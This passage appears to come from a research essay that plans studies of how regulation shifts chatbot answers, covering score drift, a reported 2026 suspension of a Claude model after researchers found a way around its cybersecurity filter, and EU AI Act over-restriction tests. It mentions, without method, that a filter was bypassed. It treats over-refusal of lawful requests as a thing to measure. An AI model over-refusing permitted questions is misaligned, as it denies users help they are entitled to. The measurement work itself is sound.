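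To measure drift in the month before the 2026 midterm elections, Vasilyev averaged the differences between the scores a chatbot gave the same presidential action on two different days. For Gemini and the Claude models, the average difference was 0.46 to 0.62 points after 25 days, but most of it was already there after one day, and the additional drift was at most 0.14 points. Researchers who ask once before a rule and once after it would therefore mostly measure random variation, whereas averages over many replies could reveal a shift of a few tenths of a point. The choice of questions also matters, because the scores for a quarter of the actions differed by more than 0.6 to 0.7 points after 25 days.

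### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

One US episode may have changed a chatbot's filters while the model behind them stayed the same. The only detailed account used here is SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, from a project that tests which requests AI models refuse. It gives the following timeline:

- 9 June 2026: Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. Requests that trigger a filter go to a less capable model, Opus 4.8.
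- 12 June: the US Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, after researchers at Amazon report a way around the cybersecurity filter. Anthropic can't check every user's nationality, so it shuts the model down for everyone.
- 1 July: Fable 5 returns with filters that block more cybersecurity tasks. Some routine coding requests now go to Opus 4.8 as well.

SpeechMap is an advocacy project and says it drafted the post with Claude's help. A study would need to confirm the dates and the terms of the return in documents from Anthropic and the Commerce Department.

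If the account is right, the episode has features that most regulatory milestones lack. The order came without public warning, three days after launch, which left little time to anticipate it. Because its subject was narrow, the prediction is clear. More cybersecurity requests should go to Opus 4.8, while requests about tax policy or poetry should be unaffected. If Anthropic changed only the filters, a new model can't explain the difference, though researchers would need Anthropic to confirm that the weights stayed the same.

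The right outcome to measure would be the share of requests that go to Opus 4.8. A refusal count would miss many of these requests, because Opus 4.8 may still answer the question, though less well. According to SpeechMap, the API identifies the model that replied, so a script could record the share directly.

The main difficulty is the baseline, because there were three days in which to collect one. SpeechMap ran its prompts after the model returned and reports "movement in a small fraction of prompts", but it doesn't give the fraction or say what it compared the replies with. Its prompts mainly test what models will help people say, so the overall change could be small even if the cybersecurity filters became much stricter. For example, if 2% of the prompts concerned cybersecurity and the share of those going to Opus 4.8 rose from 20% to 50%, the overall share would rise by 0.6 percentage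 points. SpeechMap mentions that The Verge and NBC News tested the filters after launch and found that even "what are mitochondria" could trigger them. If the journalists kept their prompts and replies, those might be the best baseline left.

Even with a baseline, a before-after comparison would not isolate the effect of the government's order, because Anthropic might have strengthened the cybersecurity filter anyway after Amazon's researchers showed how to get around it. The order's effect is the difference between the 1 July filters and those Anthropic would have chosen on its own after reading Amazon's report. Records of the negotiations could help establish this difference, but SpeechMap says none are public.

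The biology filter is even harder to interpret because, as SpeechMap points out, the outputs would be the same whether the government made no demands about it or found that the existing filter already met them. Other companies' models are also doubtful controls. According to SpeechMap, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners at the administration's request, so the same pressure was already affecting a competitor. Opus 4.8, queried directly, would be a better control for changes Anthropic was making to all its models, unless it got the new filters too.

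### The EU dates

No published study appears to estimate how the AI Act changed chatbot outputs, either around 2 August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began, or around 2 August 2026, when enforcement began. AI Watchman's rounds happen to span the first date, and their results barely changed. The moderation tool flagged 90 entries on 28 July and 89 on 11 August, and DeepSeek refused 95 and then 96.

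These figures provide almost no evidence about the Act's effects. Both systems were older than the duties, so there was little reason to expect them to change that week. The articles are also about social issues rather than weapons and cyberattacks, where the Act might make a model more cautious.

One prediction is that the Act will have no visible effect on answers, as its text suggests for most subjects. A competing prediction is over-restriction, in which a company refuses lawful requests to be on the safe side. Legal scholars use the term *collateral censorship* for a similar pattern, in which an intermediary removes too much because it risks liability for harmful content but gains little from any one lawful item. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* applies the term to GPT-5's refusals to repeat allegations about real people.

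For ordinary questions, no effect seems much more likely than over-restriction. The Act has no fine for a single bad answer, so companies have less reason to over-restrict. If over-restriction did occur, it should appear in answers to lawful requests close to the risks in the EU's code of practice, such as questions about the history of nerve agents or how to recognise a phishing email. It should also be stronger after August 2026, when fines became possible.

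### A test with accounts inside and outside the EU

Researchers could test these predictions by querying the same chatbot from inside and outside the EU. Ireland and the UK are a convenient pair because both use English and only Ireland is in the EU. The UK has its own online safety law, so adding a third country, such as New Zealand, would help show whether a difference came from Ireland or the UK.

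The team would send each country's accounts the same prompts on the same days, with search and memory off. About 100 prompts should be lawful requests near the code's risk subjects, and another 100 should be controls on subjects such as cooking and local history. The team should use several accounts per country because companies often introduce changes to some users before others. With five Irish and five British accounts, if location makes no difference, the chance that refusals would rise more on every Irish account than on any British one is 1 in 252.

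As long as new releases reach both countries together, the remaining error comes mostly from chance variation in the replies, and the team can reduce that by collecting more of them. Suppose the chatbot refuses about 20% of the borderline prompts, and the team collects 1,000 replies to them per country before the event and another 1,000 after it. The standard error of the difference-in-differences is at most:

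√(4 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points

The smallest detectable effect is then about 7 points. With 4,000 replies per country in each period, it falls to about 3.5 points. Wang and colleagues sent consumer apps 150 queries every three hours. At that pace per account, five accounts could collect 4,000 replies in about 16 hours.

Comparing countries would miss a filter that a company added worldwide, so the team should also report the change in each country. An equal rise across countries on the borderline prompts, with no rise on the controls, would be consistent with a worldwide response to the Act, but also with an ordinary safety update.

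The Commission's enforcement powers have already begun, so a team that starts now can only compare the two countries as they are. But the Commission's first order or fine against a provider of a general-purpose model would be another event to study, and it would probably alarm other companies more than the start of those powers. Nobody knows when it will come, so the team would need to have its accounts running beforehand.

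Researchers could study an earlier milestone, the EU's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which applies from 2 December 2026. Because requesting the banned images would be unethical and in some cases illegal, they can instead test for over-restriction with lawful requests that a crude filter might block, such as a painting in the style of a classical nude or a medical diagram of breastfeeding. The predicted effect is strong enough for a small study to detect, and eight weeks remain to collect a baseline.
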